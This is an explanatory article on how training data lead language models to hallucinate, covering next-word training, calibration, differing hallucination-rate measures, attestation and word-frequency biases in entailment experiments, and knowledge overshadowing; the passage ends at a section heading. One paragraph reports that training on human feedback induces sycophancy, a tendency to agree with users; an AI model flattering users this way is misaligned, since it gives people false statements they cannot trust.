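# How training data cause hallucination in language models: memorised sentences, statistical patterns, missing facts and repeated text

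## How a language model learns from text, and what counts as hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one word at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developers train it on, which for the largest models includes much of the public web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of what they write about well-known subjects is right, but some of it is wrong and written in the same fluent, confident tone. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

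In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know. Such errors can be expensive. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases.

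The training text is one of several causes of hallucination. A corpus repeats some sentences thousands of times, mentions some facts once and omits most facts. It also contains falsehoods. Any of these can later lead the model to give a wrong answer.

### Predicting the next word

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", a language model assigns a probability to each word that could follow, perhaps 0.60 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "Sydney" and small amounts to everything else. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters.) During training, a program looks up the word that came next in the corpus and calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the word was "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.5. A model that had given "Canberra" a probability of only 0.01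 would get a penalty of 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the penalty a little smaller, and moves on to more text.

Training does not check the text against a separate source of facts. If every document in the corpus gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same adjustments would push the probability of "Sydney" towards 1. The model learns the correct answer, Canberra, because people mostly write true things about capitals. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, says that models absorb inaccurate statements and fiction along with everything else, and that training includes no explicit mechanism for telling true from false.

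A language model can predict text well and still generate false statements, even when its training corpus contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can sensibly suggest either "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a program that composes whole sentences of this type from nothing will almost always write false ones, because the vast majority of possible combinations of person, meal, restaurant and day never happened. Any model that predicts text can also generate it, because the product of its probabilities for each successive word is a probability for the whole sentence.

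### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which runs the next-word procedure above over the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text, something like a very good autocomplete. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to steer its later ones. Many papers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

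Pretraining and later training affect a model's errors differently. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and most of the gaps in its knowledge also arise there. Later training can remove some of the falsehoods that a base model has picked up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PGGB study, cites evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Later training can also introduce new errors. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which can lead to false statements whatever the corpus contains.

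### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

Researchers have checked models' statements against different things, such as a source text or facts about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word back to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Their modern counterpart is a model's summary of a news article. The article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the summary says the company exceeded expectations. The article alone is enough to show the error. In their other example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, and checking this requires information from outside the conversation.

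Hallucination is usually called intrinsic when the output contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic when it contradicts the world or the training data. Intrinsic errors can occur even on elementary tasks. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. This error is intrinsic because the word was in the prompt. It arose because the model represents words as multi-letter tokens, and adding more facts to the training data would not obviously have helped. Facts that are missing from the training data, or rare in it, mainly cause extrinsic errors.

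A prompt can contradict facts about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination, but one who studies general knowledge would not. They propose that every test specify which source to treat as correct, which seems right, though many tests don't do this.

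*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a statement as an extrinsic hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. It is also not hallucinating when it repeats an error that some document in its training data supports. The distinction is useful because more data can supply missing facts, whereas reducing invention may require making the model decline to answer more often. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the choice of definition affects what a test measures.

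The narrow definition is awkward for tracing falsehoods to the corpus because it excludes the plainest case, a model that repeats a myth because the corpus contained it. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, since few developers publish their training data. Bang and colleagues build their own questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The broader definition, which covers false or unsupported statements presented as fact, avoids both problems. The two definitions would coincide if the corpus had no errors, because no false statement could then have support.

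### Remembering a sentence and remembering a fact

Memorisation means that a model has stored specific content from its training text, either word for word or as facts. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for verbatim memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. It tests for factual memorisation by asking a question in new words. For instance, a model trained on an encyclopedia-style article about cats' eyes should be able to answer "Why can cats see so well in the dark?" without reciting any of the article.

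To separate the two, they trained models on documents about invented events, so the models could hardly have learned the answers anywhere else. When these documents made up half or all of the training text, the models appeared to memorise them word for word, without a visible period in which their learning carried over to related text. The researchers therefore cut the share to 5%. Models also learned the facts better from varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts, than from structured lists of the same facts.

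Some researchers use "memorisation" only for storing exact sentences and call stored facts "knowledge". In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) make this distinction. Storing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation, and being able to use the fact in any wording is knowledge. They also grant that knowledge is itself a form of memorisation, of meanings instead of words. This broader definition is more useful, because a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning and must have stored it. A user who asks a factual question wants the model to recall a stored fact, and a model that had stored none would have only general patterns to answer from.

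### Three questions about a false answer

Suppose that Henrika Solvander, a fictional glassmaker, was born in Turku, Finland, and that one local-history newsletter in the corpus mentions this. A user asks a model where she was born, and the model answers "Stockholm".

A language model probably won't learn a fact that its training corpus mentions only once. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the corpus repeats them often. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share seen exactly once sets an approximate minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. But a model may also give a wrong answer about a fact it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text up to the point where each fact appeared. The strongest models tested, including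 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could then supply 95–98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions about the same facts, without written reasoning before the answer, they failed on 25–33%. A model might correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there.

That gap is real, but the test makes it look wide because a model passed only if it answered four questions about each fact, two in each direction, and got each one right more than half the time. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and a model is less likely to be able to recall facts from a newsletter from Turku.

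A more common pattern may have displaced the fact. "Solvander" looks like a Swedish surname, and a corpus mentions many people with Swedish surnames who came from Stockholm. Zucchet and colleagues observed this kind of pattern forming in small models trained on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about individuals, and they began to connect particular people with particular facts only later. A model that has stalled at this point for Solvander can do no better than favour a common city. Better documented facts can be displaced too. If twenty documents gave her birthplace as Turku and two thousand mentioned her workshop in Stockholm, the model might still answer "Stockholm", even though the corpus contained the fact often enough.

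A missing fact explains why the model did not answer "Turku", but not why it answered "Stockholm" instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates in three attempts: 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Models guess partly because of pretraining, since writers seldom begin a sentence about someone's birth and then break off to admit they don't know the date. Most tests of models also give no credit for abstaining, so guessing raises the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

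### Calibration, or the honest forecaster

The model's probabilities may already contain the information it needs to abstain. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This does not require much skill, since, as Kalai and Vempala point out, a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless.

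Suppose a model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.3 as Solvander's birthplace, and three in ten people about whom it has equally little information do come from Stockholm. The model is calibrated. But its answer has to name one city, and that answer doesn't show the model's uncertainty. If it names Stockholm every time for such people, seven in ten answers will be false.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model systematically gave some group of texts too much probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the training penalty, so a model that has reached a minimum of the penalty should have few such biases left. The evidence supports this, at least for short answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes strong support for calibration in base models at the level of the next token, which is meaningful for a multiple-choice question because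 the entire answer is one letter. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its results before reinforcement learning and matched them less closely afterwards.

Calibration is harder to define for longer answers, because one fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala note that old "trigram" models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish. They therefore define calibration over whole pieces of information. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated should likewise specify what the probabilities refer to.

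### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Researchers who report a "hallucination rate" do not all divide by the same total. Two versions matter most for work on training data. Kalai and Vempala use false statements as a share of all the statements that a model generates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, instead leave the correct answers out of the total:

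wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The firm also calls this the hallucination rate, and its current test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the formula. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. Two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions and giving no partly correct answers, show how much the measures can differ.

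| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 60 |
| False share of the answers given | 33% | 50% |
| Guessing rate | 75% | 25% |

A larger share of the answers Model B gives are false because it has learned less, but its guessing rate is much lower because it abstains more. The guessing rate also depends on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident, an instruction ordinary users seldom give.

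Mix-ups between these measures are easy to find. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Artificial Analysis figure as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those percentages add up to more than 100, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" in another sense, to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, abstentions included. By that count, Model A scores 30% and Model B 20%.

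## The entailment tests: memorised sentences and word frequency

A model that invents a birthday usually lacks the fact, but other errors occur because the model relies on something it has stored when it should use the text in the prompt. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using a task that requires no factual knowledge.

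### Does the premise imply the hypothesis?

The task is natural language inference, also called textual entailment. The model reads two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "Google bought YouTube" implies "Google owns YouTube". The reverse doesn't hold, because a company can own another without having bought it. Summarising a document takes the same skill, since every sentence of a good summary should follow from the source text.

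In the main dataset, Levy/Holt, the two statements in each item mention the same two people, places or things but differ in the predicate, the verb phrase that connects them. McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 test items from the part of the dataset where one statement implies the other but not the reverse. The right answer is "yes" for half of the items and depends only on the predicates, so a model that understood the predicates could ignore the names. The researchers also repeated one experiment on RTE-1, a set of 800 items with longer and more varied sentences.

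They tested three large models of the time: Meta's LLaMA-65B, Google's PaLM-540B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, while OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and trained it on human feedback. Each prompt contained four worked examples, the test item and a choice of entailment, neutral or contradiction. The researchers counted the last two as "no". Without the worked examples, LLaMA and PaLM scored close to chance.

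### Hypotheses that the model already accepts

Attestation bias is the tendency to judge that a statement (the hypothesis) follows from a text (the premise) because the statement itself appeared in training. Measuring it directly would require searching the training corpus for each hypothesis, but the corpora were secret or too large to search. McKenna and colleagues instead showed the models each hypothesis without its premise and asked whether it was true, unknown or false. The prompt included one example of each answer, such as "Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees" for unknown. They counted a hypothesis as attested for a model if the model chose "true".

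They then compared the answers to the entailment question. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to 78% of the items with attested hypotheses and 64% of the others. True statements in the dataset might follow from their premises more often, which could explain the difference. To break the link between premise and hypothesis, the researchers kept the hypothesis and the names but replaced the premise's predicate with a random one that suited the same types of name. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. They treated "no" as the right answer to every altered item and counted each "yes" as a hallucination.

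| Share of "yes" answers | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original premise, attested hypothesis | 63.6% | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Original premise, other hypothesis | 37.1% | 63.6% | 41.2% |
| Random premise, attested hypothesis | 39.7% | 41.3% | 39.9% |
| Random premise, other hypothesis | 20.7% | 18.8% | 19.9% |

With random premises, the models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "yes" when the hypothesis was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so pretraining alone must be enough to produce the effect.

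The claim in the paper's abstract that models make this error "regardless of the premise" is too strong. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to 78% of attested hypotheses, but to only 41% when the premise became irrelevant, so the premise mattered. All three models rejected about 60% of attested hypotheses after a random premise.

Instructing GPT-3.5 to disregard whether the individual statements were true barely helped. It still wrongly answered "yes" to 39.0% of attested hypotheses and 17.6% of the others, the same ratio as before.

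The bias matters whenever someone asks a model questions about a document, such as the legal texts and company rulebooks that McKenna and colleagues mention. Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave a rulebook allows, and the rulebook doesn't say. A model might give a figure that is common in other companies' policies. That figure would come from the training corpus, and nothing in the prompt would support it.

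### Names as an index to memory

If a model recalls a stored statement, something in the item must cue the recall. McKenna and colleagues proposed that names do this, much as an entry in a book's index leads to a page. To test this, they made three altered versions of the dataset, in which one original item paired "India exports tons of rice" with the conclusion "India exports rice". The first version replaced names with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"). The second used names rarely mentioned in a large news archive ("Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies"), and the third used names mentioned there often ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"). They made the same replacements in both statements, so the right answers stayed the same.

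| Recall: share of valid implications accepted | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

Recall fell in every case. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, changed much less. The two measures imply that GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to about 74% of the original items but only 40% of those with common new names. The original names had prompted "yes" answers both where the implication held and where it didn't.

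Common names lowered recall by 6 to 11 points more than rare ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the more text about something a model was trained on, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it. A simpler explanation may be that the model is again judging whether the hypothesis is true instead of whether it follows from the premise. A model that has stored a lot about Helsinki has some information that counts against the city exporting apples, but it has stored little about Sloterdijk either way. If so, its ability to reason about Helsinki may be unharmed.

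The evidence that names act as an index to memorised sentences is strongest for GPT-3.5. PaLM lost the most recall when placeholders replaced the names, but this may be partly because "location X exports food Y" is an odd sentence. On RTE-1, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 96.5% to 80.5% when the names were replaced with common new ones, while PaLM's fell only about two points with either common or rare names. LLaMA's recall rose from 52.5% to 60.5% with rare names, but the researchers suspected that RTE-1 was too hard for LLaMA.

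### Rare predicates and common ones

Relative frequency bias is the tendency to judge that one phrase implies another when the second is more common in the corpus. This ignores meaning but often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply. For example, anyone who sprints also runs, but plenty of running isn't sprinting, so writers have more occasions to use "run". In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared pairs of verbs from WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, such as "whisper" to "talk". They found that the general verbs were about three times as frequent on average.

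Pairs where the shortcut fails are easy to construct. "Ilse auditioned for the orchestra" does not imply "Ilse played for the orchestra", because the orchestra may have turned her down. But "auditioned" is much rarer than "played", so the shortcut gives "yes". It can also reject a valid implication. If the police caught a thief, they apprehended the thief, but "apprehended" is the rarer word, so the shortcut gives "no".

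To test for this bias, McKenna and colleagues first had to stop the models from relying on memorised facts. They used random premises, so that "no" was always the right answer, and placeholders, so that no item mentioned a real person or place. This seemed to block memory, as GPT-3.5 now judged only 2 of the 1,784 hypotheses to be true, and LLaMA 111. The average rate of wrong "yes" answers across the models fell from 31.3% to 16.6%.

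The researchers estimated how common each predicate was from Google's counts of phrases in books published between 1950 and 2019. They then compared items where the hypothesis's predicate was at least five times as common as the premise's with items where the premise's predicate was at least five times as common as the hypothesis's. LLaMA wrongly answered "yes" to 26.9% of the first group and 18.0% of the second, GPT-3.5 to 23.8% and 14.0%, and PaLM to 11.5% and 5.8%. The models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make this error when the hypothesis had the more common predicate.

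When the real names were put back, the ratios shrank to between 1.1 and 1.4. McKenna and colleagues took this to mean that models use memorised statements when they can and fall back on word frequency when they can't. The figures fit that reading, but they also show that frequency has a modest effect, since even without names, most "yes" errors would have remained if every item had come from the group with rarer hypotheses.

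### Scores on items that go against each bias

A shortcut that usually gives the right answer can make a model look better than it is. McKenna and colleagues therefore split the original items by whether each shortcut gave the right answer. For attestation, the favourable items were those where the hypothesis was attested and followed from the premise, or was not attested and did not follow. The measure below takes account of the model's confidence in its answers, and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect performance.

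| Score | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation gives the right answer | 65.5 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Attestation gives the wrong answer | 8.1 | 10.8 | 31.5 |
| Frequency gives the right answer | 41.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Frequency gives the wrong answer | 34.3 | 41.0 | 51.7 |

On items where relying on attestation would give the wrong answer, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. Frequency made a difference of only 7 to 12 points. Replacing names with placeholders narrowed the attestation gap for every model and widened the frequency gap to between 13 and 16 points.

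Each model took the test on items sorted by its own attestation scores. The wording of a statement might therefore lead GPT-3.5 to choose "true" in one prompt and "entailment" in the other even if it had not memorised the statement, especially as both answers were option A. To check for such quirks, the researchers sorted the items again by a majority vote of the three models. GPT-3.5's gap shrank from 74 points to 47, which suggests that its own quirks had contributed a good deal to the original gap. The gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly.

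Even with items sorted by vote and names replaced by placeholders, a gap of 19 to 25 points remained. Stored facts about particular people and places can't easily explain this gap, because the items no longer mentioned any. The unfavourable items may have been harder, or their predicates may make almost any statement sound true. Attestation bias is real in these models, but the largest drops in the table probably have another cause as well.

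### Later models and attempts at a remedy

McKenna and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4, without worked examples, and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 85.1 on items where attestation gave the right answer, 15 points above the best possible score from guessing. On items where attestation gave the wrong answer, it scored 67.6, 6 points above guessing. It beat guessing by 8 points where word frequency gave the right answer and by 3 points where frequency gave the wrong one.

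Cheng and colleagues looked for the frequency bias in four newer models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and a small DeepSeek model. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on items where the bias favoured the wrong answer. Fine-tuning the models on inference data widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, mainly by raising scores on items where the bias favoured the right answer. Those scores rose by 7 to 18 points for the three smaller models. Scores on the other items changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Much of what looked like better reasoning was therefore limited to items that the models could get right by relying on word frequency.

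To counter the other bias, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, had designed counterfactual fine-tuning examples, which are logically valid but untrue, so that a model could not rely on remembered facts. Yet in the entailment-graph data used for the frequency study, predicates in the hypotheses were nearly six times as frequent as those in the premises when the answer was "yes", and less than a third as frequent when it was "no". A model could do well on such data by learning this frequency pattern, so training examples that block one shortcut may teach another unless researchers also balance word frequencies.

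Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) worked around the bias in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. They had a model rewrite each premise into several versions that it already classed as true, then combined its answers to the resulting questions.

A related weakness is that language models, like people, tend to reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; therefore whales can fly", according to the research reviewed in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). Some newer models seem to have largely overcome this. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models on syllogisms where logic agreed with intuition and on others where it did not. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 82% correct to 35%, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B from 85%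 to 54%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 98.6%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 99.2% to 98.4%. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, because GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

A conclusion can be believable without having appeared in the training data, so these results don't measure attestation bias itself. But they are a good reason not to assume that current models share the near-random scores of 2023. Researchers still test for the weakness. A recent syllogism competition, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew the more believability influenced its answers.

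### What behaviour can show about a closed corpus

The name swaps were controlled experiments on the prompt. They changed only the names and left the correct answers the same, but the models answered differently. This shows that the names influenced the answers, regardless of what the training corpus contained.

The test for memorised sentences does not establish that any particular hypothesis appeared in the training corpus. "Attested" means only that the model labelled the hypothesis as true, which it can do even if the hypothesis never appeared in training. The model may have combined other facts, or the statement may just sound plausible. The model may also be hallucinating, like the chatbots that confidently invented meanings for PGGB. Models also fail to recall some of their training data, so some hypotheses that did appear in training must have been classed as unattested. The frequency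 test has a similar weakness, because it used counts from books instead of counts from the models' own corpora.

The agreement between three separately trained models makes a common origin in pretraining likely. Nobody deliberately taught LLaMA or PaLM to judge implications by remembered facts, and neither had any fine-tuning that could have taught this by accident. But researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an answer comes from a memorised sentence or from a belief built out of many related sentences. To tell these apart, they need either a corpus in which they can count the documents that support each answer, or models that they train themselves with and without a given text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' documents about invented events make the second method possible.

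### Real and invented names in whole documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the name-swapping method from single sentences to whole documents and newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document, with invented people, places, companies, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original had fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also had to add up. The researchers instructed the models to use only the document and to give a set reply if it did not contain the answer.

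All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means nearly 1.8 times as many errors. More reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points at its highest.

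These questions had open answers, so Tighidet and colleagues could check whether a wrong answer was the fact from the original article. McKenna's yes-or-no items did not allow this check. Tighidet and colleagues reported that it rarely was, with rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. Invented names might give a model nothing to recall, so they also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates were still low, at 2.0% to 3.2%.

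Those percentages probably make copying look rarer than it was. For the second test, the researchers averaged over all questions and entered a zero for every question a model never got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 307 wrong answers out of 3,000, and its reported rate was 2.8%. Copied facts could make up from 3% to 28% of its wrong answers, depending on whether they fell on questions it missed once or all ten times. Most errors were still something other than direct copying, so familiarity must help models in some further way that the experiment does not identify.

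Tighidet and colleagues also looked directly at the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think, for which counts of how often names occur were available. If repeated exposure makes stored associations easier to use, documents with very common names should lose the most accuracy when invented names replace them. For each of the 100 documents, the researchers averaged the counts of its names and compared the logarithm of that average with the drop in accuracy. They found no clear link. The correlation was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03), slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

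This does not contradict McKenna's finding about common names, which concerned unfamiliar statements such as Helsinki exporting apples. It is also a fairly weak test of whether exposure matters. All the documents were about famous subjects, so even the rarer names may have been common enough for the model to learn. A single very common name, such as that of a large country, can also dominate a document's average. Finally, the frequency of a name does not show how often the corpus stated the fact that a question asked about, or whether a better-known fact about the same name was competing with it.

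## Popular facts that displace rarer ones

A language model can get a fact wrong even when its training corpus stated it correctly. When asked who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered "Kaplan". The lead author is Yi Tay, but Jared Kaplan wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of overshadowing, in which a more common, related fact displaces a rarer one when the model answers. Overshadowing depends on how often the corpus states each of the two competing facts, unlike the relative frequency bias in the entailment tests, which depended on how common a predicate was.

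### A hundred sentences against one

Suppose a corpus contains a museum catalogue. A hundred entries have the form "The Alder vase in the Brandt collection came from Florence", each naming a different vase, and one reads "The Marlow vase in the Brandt collection came from Delft". A model that uses the names can learn to give Delft a probability close to 1 for the Marlow vase. A model that ignores the names and uses only overall frequency gives every vase a 100/101 (99.0%) chance of coming from Florence and a 1/101 (1.0%) chance of coming from Delft. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated over the whole collection, but if the model always picks the likelier city, it will be wrong about the Marlow vase every time, even though every entry in the catalogue is true.

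Ignoring the names adds little to the average next-word penalty in training. The penalty is about 0.01 for each Florence entry and 4.6 for the Delft entry, an average of 0.056. With two Florence entries for each Delft entry, the average would be 0.64. Learning the exception therefore reduces the average penalty less when the counts are more lopsided.

### The log-linear law

Facts are hard to count in real text because one fact can be expressed in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues built artificial sentences from random tokens. The common and rare sentences in each group shared most of their tokens but differed in a short part, like the vase's name, and in their answers. The researchers set the ratio of common to rare sentences at 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 or 100:1, with 100 groups for each ratio. They trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on these sentences and then tested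 whether the models could supply the answers, so every rare fact in the test had appeared in training.

The relative hallucination rate, R, is the share of rare prompts that get the common answer, divided by the share of common prompts that get it. R excludes other wrong answers. If a model gives the common answer to 72% of the rare prompts and 90% of the common ones, R is 80%.

The researchers varied one quantity at a time and fitted a line to each set of results:

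R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀)

P is relative popularity, the ratio of common to rare sentences. L is relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinctive word "singer" is one of seven tokens, so L is 7. One model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un". S is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants. Each tenfold increase in P, L or S adds a fixed number of percentage points to R.

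The 2025 paper shows these results mainly as graphs, but *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for an earlier version of the experiment.

| Relative hallucination rate | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
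| Pythia-2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 90.3% |

Llama's results lie close to a straight line. A line through its first and last figures gives 87% at 25:1 and 94% at 50:1, both within three points of the measured rates. The same method gives 63% for Pythia-1B at 25:1, far below the measured 80%. Error clearly grows with imbalance, but a straight line describes that growth only roughly, and it cannot hold beyond an error rate of 100%.

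The 2025 paper also used the lines from the artificial sentences to predict errors after fine-tuning on invented facts in ordinary English. In one task, five unrelated events all had the location "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate. This accuracy is surprising because Llama-2-7B's rate at 10:1 in the 2024 experiments ranged from 46% for questions about dates to 73% for questions containing "not". Popularity and model size were the same in both tasks, so something else, perhaps relative length, must explain the difference.

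### Larger models

The law predicts that a larger model will make more of these errors if the training data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at compressing text into general patterns, and that rare facts are easily lost in the process. People usually expect larger models to make fewer errors, with some reason, since *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models recalled scholarly references better.

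The paper's evidence that model size matters is weaker than its evidence that popularity does. The largest Pythia model has more than 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its average rate was only five points higher, and at ratios of 50:1 and 100:1 its rate was lower. Llama had a higher average rate than any Pythia model, but it differs from them in more ways than size.

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on similar artificial sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% and then fell as the models learned the rare facts. Larger models reached the peak sooner but recovered faster. Recovery took longer with larger datasets, which contained more rare facts.

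The catalogue suggests why models recover. Once a predictor has learned to predict Florence, the single Delft entry accounts for 4.6 of the catalogue's remaining 5.6 points of penalty, so further training concentrates on it. Whether a larger model makes more errors may therefore depend on when training stops. This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, since Zhang and colleagues say they trained until the models converged. But it does mean that their law can't safely be used to forecast that hallucination will keep rising as models grow.

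### Ordinary text and a correction while answering

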